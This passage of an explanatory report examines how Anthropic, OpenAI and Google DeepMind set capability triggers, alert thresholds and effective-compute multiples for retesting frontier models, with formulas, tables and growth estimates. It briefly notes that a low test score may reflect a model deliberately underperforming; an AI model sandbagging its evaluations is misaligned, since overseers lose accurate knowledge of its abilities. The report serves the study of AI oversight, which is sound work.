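# Alert thresholds and effective-compute multiples in AI developers' safety frameworks

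## What a capability trigger does, and the three frameworks that use one

A capability trigger is a rule that requires an AI developer to act once its model, or the pace at which models improve, reaches a stated point. Depending on the rule, the developer must then run more tests, alert its leadership, add safeguards or tell the outside world. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading developers, have each written such triggers into a safety framework, which is a published set of rules for testing the company's strongest models and deciding which safeguards they need.

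Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its framework that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had one by December 2025, and nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. The thresholds most often cover helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research.

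The drafting of these frameworks now matters outside the companies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the company frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess the thresholds they use.

### Why developers have to test

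Developers build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, in stages. In pretraining, software adjusts billions of numerical weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across a huge collection of documents. This takes a great deal of computation, or "compute". Post-training then adjusts the model further, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a high score.

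Even with the same weights, a model will often manage tasks it failed before if it is given a web browser, a place to run code or more computing time per answer. OpenAI made a similar point in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to justify more frequent, automated testing, saying that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

Developers don't write a model's abilities into it, and the finished weights don't include a list of them. The abilities are also hard to predict from the size of the training run. The post *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives the example of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which it says emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. In-context learning isn't dangerous in itself, so the example shows only that such a jump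 can happen, not how often it does.

Anthropic ran into the forecasting problem. In an October 2024 entry in its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) conceded that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold "scaling buffer" its policy mentioned. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale. Nearly two years later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as one limitation of its argument about misaligned models.

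So developers test their models, but a test shows only what the testers managed to draw out. Drawing out a model's capabilities is called elicitation, and it includes better prompts, access to tools, fine-tuning (a little extra training aimed at the task) and more computation per answer. It can change the result a lot. Suppose a model completes some hacking task on one attempt in ten. A tester who runs it once will most likely record a failure, but one who runs the same model ten times and can recognise a working answer will record a success about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 if the attempts are independent.

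A high score on a sound test is good evidence that the ability exists, but a low score may reflect a weak model, weak elicitation, or a model that deliberately underperforms, a possibility OpenAI lists as a subject for research. Anthropic admitted in the same October 2024 entry that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, including best-of-N, the repeated sampling in the example above, but it considered the risk of a serious underestimate low.

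In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that even a skilled team can elicit everything that people on the internet will elicit after release, and concluded that developers should set their thresholds with that in mind. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how large a safety margin to leave.

### Fixed levels and measures of change

An absolute trigger fires when a model reaches a fixed level of capability, regardless of how good the previous model was. One example is OpenAI's threshold for Critical cybersecurity capability, the upper of its two capability tiers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model meets this threshold if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps.

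A relative trigger fires when a model, or the pace of progress, has changed by a set amount since some reference point. According to a summary in the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's first framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least once per doubling of effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms). That rule dates from 2023, and fixed multiples like it have largely disappeared from current frameworks. It is still the simplest example because it depends only on the amount of change.

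Absolute and relative triggers each miss some cases. In a hypothetical example, a developer builds five models in a row and gives each a test scored from 0 to 100, on which 60 marks dangerous ability. The absolute trigger fires at a score of 60 or more. The relative trigger fires when the score has at least doubled since the previous model.

| Model | Score | Multiple of previous score | Absolute trigger | Relative trigger |
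|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | silent | – |
| B | 8 | 2.0 | silent | fires |
| C | 20 | 2.5 | silent | fires |
| D | 55 | 2.75 | silent | fires |
| E | 63 | 1.15 | fires | silent |

Model D scores 35 points higher than the model before it, and another increase of that size would put the score far above the dangerous level. Yet a developer with only the absolute trigger records D as "below the threshold", just as it did model A. The relative trigger fires at D, but it also fired at B, a weak model only slightly more capable than the one before it, and it does not fire at E, the only dangerous model.

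Real data would be less tidy, but the same problems can arise because a fixed threshold doesn't measure how fast a capability is growing, and a ratio doesn't measure how high it already is. Relative triggers based on compute have a further weakness, since the same multiple of compute may add a lot of dangerous capability or none.

A developer can partly remedy this by setting a second threshold below the dangerous one, which Google DeepMind calls an alert threshold. It can also use the two kinds of trigger in sequence, as OpenAI did in 2023. There, a doubling of effective compute set off the tests, and the test results determined the model's risk level. This sequence works only if the relative trigger is reached often enough that no dangerous model goes undetected between tests.

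### Four things a trigger can set off

"The trigger fired" is an incomplete report until one knows what had to happen next. A trigger can have four quite different consequences.

- **A new test.** The developer has to run a fresh assessment of what the model can do. The outcome may well be that nothing else needs to change.
- **An internal alarm.** The news goes to the people inside the company who can act on it. At OpenAI the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, reviews the findings and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.
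- **Added safeguards.** The developer restricts what users can get from the model, guards the weights more closely against theft, watches the model's behaviour, or holds up training or release.
- **A message to outsiders.** This may be publication, open to everyone, or notification, a message to a government or another state that the trigger has fired.

A developer can announce that a model may have crossed a capability threshold before establishing that it has, as OpenAI did with a model called Astra. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which it had not yet released.

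OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately began to monitor every use of Astra with tools and kept many workloads on hold until they met a stricter security standard, while further tests ran. On September 1, OpenAI said it now believed that Astra met the threshold. Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

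The trigger may not explain all of this. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks that summer, but it attributed the slowdown to the Astra finding, a separate security incident, and rapid progress in its internal research.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, which is a relative trigger. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications", so outsiders learned of the finding before the company had worked out what it meant for its own conduct.

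The distinction matters when drafting a trigger because the consequences of a false alarm depend on what the trigger sets off. A needless test wastes compute and staff time. Needless safeguards are more burdensome. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, not counting the delay to research. A needless notification to another state may make the next one less credible. A threshold low enough to prompt testing in time will probably be too low to justify halting a training run.

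### The three frameworks and their dates

All three frameworks have changed considerably since their first versions, so a claim about what one requires needs a date. The table draws on the version lists of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the entry for *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

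| Framework | First version | Major revisions | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0, September 19, 2023 | 2.0, October 15, 2024; 3.0, February 24, 2026 | 3.4, July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta, December 18, 2023 | 2, April 15, 2025 | 2; rewrite announced August 18, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0, May 17, 2024 | 2.0, February 4, 2025; 3.0, September 22, 2025 | 3.1, April 17, 2026 |

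Anthropic's policy has changed the most since its first version. That version (Anthropic, 2023) addressed catastrophic risks, such as thousands of deaths directly caused by a model. It tied capability levels to required safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time, as GovAI recounts. Since version 3.0, the policy has separated the company's own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. Crossing a threshold therefore commits the company to less in 2026 than it did in 2023. Version 3.4 was still in force when Zinner wrote in mid-November.

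Version 2 of OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High tier needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promises to acknowledge the change publicly.

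It is unclear how much longer OpenAI will use version 2. The trade publication eWeek, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), reported that OpenAI was rewriting "the whole thing". In its own announcement, OpenAI described the change more mildly, as evolving the framework. In late September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. It published a further account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on November 18, but does not appear to have issued a version 3 by early December 2026. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses its legal duties in California and the EU and partly overlaps with the Preparedness Framework.

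Google DeepMind builds its framework around what it calls critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. According to METR's description of version 3.0, the company sets each level by identifying the main foreseeable paths to such harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow one. The levels cover misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, in which a model itself works against its developers' intentions. Version 3.1 was the newest on Google DeepMind's list in late July 2026, and no later version is known.

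## Measuring effective compute

Effective compute is a way of comparing AI models by how much computation it would take to build each of them with the same methods. A developer can improve a model by training it longer on more chips or by finding better methods and data, and effective compute combines these gains into one number. OpenAI's first framework and Anthropic's policy before February 2026 used that number to determine when a model needed new tests.

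The idea of effective compute comes from research on algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reported that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. The paper combined that gain with the growth in physical computing to estimate the effective compute available to the largest experiments.

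### Anthropic's definition

Anthropic formally defined an effective-compute increase in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025. An increase of K means that a pretrained model performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have with K times the training compute.

Anthropic planned to track K during pretraining on a weighted mix of datasets in areas relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. But it called the measurement "an open research question" and said it might switch to another metric. Even so, a fourfold rise called for comprehensive testing. And if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training on any other model that reached 1x that model's effective compute.

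### From a loss to a multiple

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, and a developer can count it. The efficiency of the methods is harder to get at. An essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives the usual formula:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that reaches any given performance with half the compute. The efficiency gain is 2, so the effective-compute multiple, K, is 2 × 2 = 4.

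Computer logs don't record the efficiency gain, so the developer has to infer it from performance. The natural measure of performance in pretraining is the loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth power law as compute grows, with trends spanning six orders of magnitude, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

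Loss doesn't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Call this irreducible part E and subtract it from the measured loss L. What remains is the reducible loss R, and for a fixed training method it follows

R = L − E = B / C^s

where C is training compute, and B and s are constants that the developer fits to its own training runs. The exponent s sets how quickly extra compute pays off. Write R₀ for the baseline model's reducible loss and R₁ for the new model's. The compute at which the baseline method would have reached R₁, divided by the compute the baseline model actually used, is

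K = (R₀ / R₁)^(1/s)

This example uses an illustrative exponent of 0.05, so 1/s is 20. It sets E to 1.9, the value that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) subtracted in its experiments. If the baseline model has a loss of 2.50 and the new one 2.46, the reducible losses are 0.60 and 0.56. Then K = (0.60/0.56)²⁰ ≈ 4.0, so a drop of less than 2% in the loss counts as a quadrupling of compute.

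The exponent magnifies small measurement errors just as much. If the developer measures the new model's reducible loss 1% too low, K will be about 22% too high, since (1/0.99)²⁰ ≈ 1.22. In the example, an error of up to 1% either way puts K between 3.3 and 4.9.

That calculation is optimistic because the measurement covers the total loss, not just the reducible part. A 1% error in a total loss of 2.46 is more than 4% of the reducible part, and it would put K anywhere between 1.7 and 9.8. The irreducible part, E, is also an estimate. If E is 1.95 instead of 1.9, the same two models give a K of 4.5.

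The exponent matters at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 on their own small models. They cite a range of 0.092 to 0.106 from an earlier study with the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into fragments), and 0.154 from one that used a different tokenizer and different data. These exponents give very different results for the two losses in the example.

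| Exponent s | K for losses of 2.50 and 2.46 | Change in K if reducible loss reads 1% too low | Fall in reducible loss that counts as 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0 | +22% | 6.7% |
| 0.093 | 2.1 | +11% | 12% |
| 0.154 | 1.6 | +7% | 19% |

A developer that fits the curve to its own data won't face all of this spread, but it still has to extrapolate, however carefully it measures. This is because any K above 1 refers to a run of the baseline method at several times the baseline's compute, which never took place.

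### How fast methods improve

Anyone drafting a rule in terms of K also needs to know how quickly K normally rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about 5x a year, and cites a 2024 study for gains in algorithmic efficiency of roughly 2x to 6x a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of 10x to 30x a year, so a fourfold rise takes five to seven months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates 10x a year, rounded down from the product of 1.5x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from better algorithms.

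The algorithmic factor is by far the least certain of these. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates from 3x to 60x a year, and some recent estimates are below 3x.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It models capability as k × ln(compute) + b, where k measures how much capability rises with compute and b represents the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The paper therefore estimates that better methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The range runs from 1x to 50x, mostly because k differs between the Llama families. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4x a year, and using Llama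 3.1 alone gives 20x.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each capability level, it finds the models that set a new low for the training compute needed to reach that level, then fits a line through them. This method makes few assumptions, but it often has only a handful of models to fit. Epoch AI gives an example where the result is absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute, which implies a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

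Estimates that isolate particular methods are at the low end. Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without known innovations, and extrapolated a gain of 2.1x a year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's later post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts progress at about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed.

Algorithmic progress can also be estimated from prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5x to 10x a year for frontier models. Counting only open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware leaves about 3x a year from algorithms. These prices reflect the cost of running models, not training them. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gave that price-based estimate half the weight in an average with three training-based ones and got about 2.5x a year.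 He notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

| Estimate | What it tracks | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with data and model size fixed | 1.6x | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated from small models | 2.1x | – |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5x | 1.5–7.5x |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running open models | 3x | – |
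| Ho and colleagues | Benchmark capability of leading models | 6x | 1–50x |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, including post-training | 10x | 2–50x |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60x | – |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of eight, six and seven and a half months. They are surprisingly close, given that they aren't measurements of the same thing. One concerns pretraining compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and one comes from the prices of open models.

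The Epoch AI essay, whose author co-wrote some of the estimates, acknowledges that they are weak. One of his own models assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that dropping this assumption could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. "Several times a year" still seems a fair reading of the evidence, but the published work is not precise enough for a rule that depends on whether the figure is 3x or 10x.

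### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that an efficiency gain can grow with the size of the training run, which the formula so far does not account for. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance, 29 times less to reach a better level, and about 77 times less at the compute budgets of 2017.

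Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the combined gain from all the innovations studied is 3,360x since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Both have a larger effect in larger training runs. Most of the other changes tested made less than a twofold difference each.

If this is right, K depends on the choice of baseline. In the paper's example, a series of ever larger Transformers with one modern refinement gains about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage over plain Transformers, with no yearly gain.

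The same thing can happen inside one company. Suppose the baseline method has an exponent of 0.05 and a new method has 0.06. If the developer quadruples its physical compute using the new method, effective compute rises by 4^(0.06/0.05), or about 5.3x, measured against the old baseline. If the developer has adopted the new method as its baseline, the same run counts as a 4x increase. A 4x threshold that doesn't specify the baseline therefore lets the developer choose which figure to use.

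The evidence for scale dependence is only suggestive. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capabilities improved over the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of the measured gains. He points to two data-labelling companies with revenues of around $1 billion each, and as far as he can tell, most of that money comes from the big AI labs.

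### What the measure misses

Anthropic defined K for pretrained models, but much of the recent improvement has come from training after pretraining. Through reinforcement learning, a model can get much better at completing tasks without getting any better at predicting text. A developer that tracks only the pretraining loss would miss this change. Anthropic had no metric for such gains in 2025 and used a calendar rule instead. According to Epoch AI, developers publish too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to establish a trend. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

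Those models also use more computation for each answer, which K doesn't count. Tadepalli cites a study that found a developer can cut the computation per answer tenfold by using roughly 10 to 100 times more in training. If the tradeoff works in both directions, a user who lets an existing model compute ten times longer gets something like the benefit of that extra training, but K is still 1 because the weights are the same.

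Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Counting only the small model's compute would suggest that methods improved more than thirtyfold, when most of the compute went into training the teacher. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason. The apparent gain also doesn't carry over to the frontier, where no stronger model exists to distil from.

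This is an example of a more general problem with effective compute. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation that relies on the measure, acknowledges that it doesn't distinguish between reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities and reaching new ones. The difference is important for a safety rule because lower compute requirements let more people build a model of known ability, whereas a new capability may be one that no one has tested for.

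The measurement also depends on the test data. Loss figures are comparable only on the same text, and both the exponent and the irreducible loss can change with the dataset. If a developer adds a lot of training data resembling its test set, the loss on that set will fall by more than the model has improved elsewhere. Anthropic's weighted mix made K more relevant to its thresholds than ordinary web text would have, but the weights become part of the rule, so anyone checking the result would need to know them.

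A single figure can also hide uneven progress across tasks. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates fitted to earlier models held for later ones with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the best score attainable with the same compute rose each year.

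Averaging effective-compute multiples across domains can hide a large jump in one of them. Suppose a developer tracks four domains with equal weight and averages their multiples on a logarithmic scale. If its new model is at 16x in cybersecurity and 1x in the other three, the average is the fourth root of 16, or 2x, which would not trigger an alert set at 4x. Separate multiples for each domain would catch the jump, but the measurements would be noisier and there would be more false alarms.

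### Capability indices as a replacement

An alternative is to track performance directly instead of translating it into compute. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index grew out of a method that Ho and colleagues presented in a paper Google DeepMind funded and helped to write, but Epoch AI owns the index and runs it independently.

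The index borrows a technique from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then scales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the index captures gains from reinforcement learning, distillation and extra computation per answer, provided they raise benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with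 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

The error is still considerable. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. At 14 points a year, that interval spans about five and a half months of progress. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161 and 162, so the scores did not establish which of the four models was the most capable. Epoch AI has since changed how it computes the intervals, announcing a move to a Bayesian model on November 4, 2026, to improve the uncertainty estimates.

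ECI points can be roughly converted into effective compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the two anchor models are 0.84 units apart, which makes one unit about 24 ECI points. With their average k of 0.168, a fourfold rise in effective compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 4 ≈ 0.23 units, or 5 to 6 points. An error of 3.2 points, as for Claude Fable 5, corresponds to a factor of about 2.2 in effective compute. So a model that appears to have 4x the effective compute of a well-measured baseline could have anywhere from about 2x to 9x. By this estimate, the index is no more precise than a loss curve, though it covers more of what makes a model capable.

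Capability estimates also become less precise as models approach the maximum score on a benchmark. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a two-percentage-point error in the score shifts the estimated capability of a model scoring near 50% by about 0.4 points, and that of a model near 95% by 2 points. *A benchmark is a sensor* plots such sensitivity curves for several benchmarks in the index. Epoch AI has to keep adding harder tests, and it warns in its *FAQ* that new data can shift the scores of models whose own results haven't changed. A rule that compares a new model with an old score would have to specify which edition of the index to use.

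It also isn't clear that equal differences in points represent equal differences in capability. Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do with IQ. This has little effect on a ranking of models, but it matters for a trigger that fires when the score rises by a set number of points.

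For safety rules, the more serious limitation is the benchmarks' coverage. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a probable bias towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field. A model built for virology could be an example. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for software engineering and mathematics, but neither would measure a model's ability to help with a biological weapon. Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks and publish only their best results. Epoch AI partly counters this by running its own tests.

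Outsiders can compute the index but not K. Epoch AI publishes the index's code, and the project *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilt the index and extended it to four separate skills. Computing K requires the developer's loss measurements, dataset weights and baseline curve, none of which a developer has to release.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reported results from its own internal version of ECI. According to the third-party summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, as the analysis *Over eight months of progress in two* also notes, and nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce them without the internal results. The public index requires at least four usable benchmark scores for each model, and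 only the developer can supply these for a model still in training.

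## Deciding when to test again

A full capability assessment can take a team of specialists weeks, so a developer can't run one on every version of every model it trains. It needs a rule for deciding when the last assessment is out of date. OpenAI began with an effective-compute multiple of 2x, Anthropic with 4x and Google DeepMind with 6x. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a three-month time limit. None of the three companies still uses its multiple as a testing rule in its current framework.

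### The rules as first written

Anthropic's rule came first, in September 2023. Anthropic committed to testing its models for the dangerous capabilities of the next safety level after every 4x jump in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The worry was that a model could pass a dangerous level before anyone had tested it, because developers train models in discrete sizes and a serious test takes time and usually some fine-tuning. Testing at every 4x, with a 6x safety buffer, limited how far past that level a model could get.

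A model tested partway through training may fail at tasks that the finished model will manage, because it hasn't yet gone through the later stages that make it useful. To address this, Anthropic chose to fine-tune the unfinished model for the test. It added that higher safety levels might require more thorough fine-tuning at that point, and a test at every 2x increase in effective compute instead of every 4x.

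Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set a lower multiple as part of a vaguer rule. OpenAI promised to run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute increased by more than 2x or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The 2x trigger was therefore a minimum requirement, and OpenAI might need to test more often. The mention of breakthroughs covered new techniques discovered between training runs, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind covered only by testing at fixed time intervals.

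OpenAI didn't specify, alongside the rule, which earlier model to count from or what makes a breakthrough major. An example in the document's Critical tier gives a hint about scale, describing a fully autonomous AI researcher that could find and validate a 2x gain in compute efficiency. One discovery of that size would bring OpenAI's next model to the threshold for new tests with no extra chips. OpenAI didn't require testing at fixed time intervals, though its Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to the company's leadership and board.

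Google DeepMind (2024) chose the widest interval and the softest wording. In May 2024 it was "aiming to evaluate" its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 6x rule began as a plan, since the company hoped to have the whole framework running by early 2025.

The three numbers aren't directly comparable as measures of strictness, because each company would have measured effective compute on its own test data and against its own baseline.

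### How long each multiple takes

If effective compute grows by a factor G each year, a company's models reach a multiple K after

months = 12 × ln K / ln G

The table applies this to three growth rates from Anthropic. Its 2026 policy illustrates an ordinary year with 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, or 9x overall. Twice that rate of progress would fit two ordinary years into one, which gives 9 × 9, or 81x. The middle column uses Anthropic's October 2024 estimate that growth averaged about 35x a year between 2018 and 2024. That estimate multiplies 4.2x from compute, 2.8x from algorithms and an informal 3x from post-training.

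| | 9x a year | 35x a year | 81x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to reach 2x | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Months to reach 4x | 7.6 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Months to reach 6x | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Growth in three months | 1.7x | 2.4x | 3x |
| Growth in six months | 3x | 5.9x | 9x |

If effective compute grows 9x a year, testing every six months is stricter than testing at every 4x increase. The six-month test comes when effective compute has tripled, about seven weeks before it reaches 4x. At 81x a year, effective compute grows ninefold between six-monthly tests. A model passes 4x after 3.8 months and then goes more than two months without a test. A fixed schedule alone therefore fails when progress speeds up, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

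If effective compute grows 16x a year (4²), it reaches a 4x threshold in six months, just as a six-month time limit runs out. For Anthropic's original three-month limit, the matching rate is 256x a year (4⁴). For Google DeepMind's pairing of 6x with three months, it is nearly 1,300x. Most estimates of growth are far below those rates. If progress were smooth, the original 4x and 6x thresholds would hardly ever have triggered a new test before the time limit did.

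Progress inside one company isn't smooth, though. Suppose a developer starts a four-month training run the day after a test, and the run will end at 10x the effective compute of the tested model. If its effective compute builds up evenly, the run passes 4x after about seven weeks and reaches 7.5x by the time the three-month interval ends. A 4x threshold would therefore trigger a test about six weeks earlier than the three-month interval would, but only if the threshold applies to unfinished runs.

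### Anthropic's two-stage rule of October 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic divided the work into two stages. It would start with a preliminary assessment of a new or existing model. The only question at this stage was whether the model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. Either of two findings was enough:

- The model showed an effective-compute increase of 4x or more on automated tests in the domains relevant to the risks.
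- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither applied, no further testing was necessary. The same rule appears in version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework (May 2025) and lasted until the February 2026 rewrite.

Whether an update triggers a new assessment depends on which earlier model it is compared with. If a developer ships six updates after a full assessment, each with 1.3x the effective compute of the one before, no update comes near the 4x threshold when compared with its immediate predecessor. But the sixth has 1.3⁶, or about 4.8x, the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, which is enough to trigger a new assessment. Anthropic chose to compare against the last fully assessed model so that a series of small updates couldn't avoid assessment indefinitely.

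The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, could also call for a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. Anthropic gave no criteria for this, but that did little harm because the provision let the officer add an assessment and didn't mention waiving one. The provision was also the only part of the rule that allowed a quick response to a new elicitation technique.

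A bigger problem is that Anthropic promised to test its models "routinely" but set no interval for the preliminary assessments. A 4x jump in effective compute can't trigger anything until someone measures it. Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 commitment to test in the middle of training if the jump happened then. It did plan to track effective compute during pretraining, which would reveal a jump as it happened, but it put this in a footnote, and a plan is weaker than the earlier commitment.

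A model that met the standard had to undergo a four-part comprehensive assessment. Anthropic's staff would first map the most likely routes from the model's abilities to a catastrophe. They would then run tests meant to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a low score wasn't just the result of a badly designed test.

The staff would also try to elicit as much ability from the model as a realistic attacker could. They would use a version without the safety training that makes it refuse requests, and would at least fine-tune it to follow instructions and use tools. They would then informally forecast how much further training and better elicitation might raise the results before the next round of tests.

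Anthropic wanted the tests and the resulting decision finished "within about a month" of the trigger, but the models keep improving during that month. With six months before the trigger and one month of testing, the newest model could have 3.6 times the effective compute of the last model the company cleared if effective compute grows 9x a year, or about 13 times if it grows 81x a year.

The findings went into a report for Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the company had shown that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed any threshold for which it had not shown this.

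If a model was "just barely below" a threshold, the officer could also limit further training to less than the default 4x until stronger safeguards were ready. If the officer set the cap at 2x and effective compute grew 9x a year, the company would reach the cap in 3.8 months, compared with 7.6 months for 4x. It would then have to pause further scaling if the safeguards weren't ready.

This was optional and also appeared in a footnote, but the idea behind it is good, because a fixed multiple lets a model just below a dangerous level grow as much before the next test as one far below it. Anthropic's 2023 suggestion of testing every 2x at higher safety levels followed the same logic. A new rule could shrink the permitted step automatically as test results approach the threshold, so that it doesn't depend on one officer's decision.

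### Why elicitation ran on a calendar

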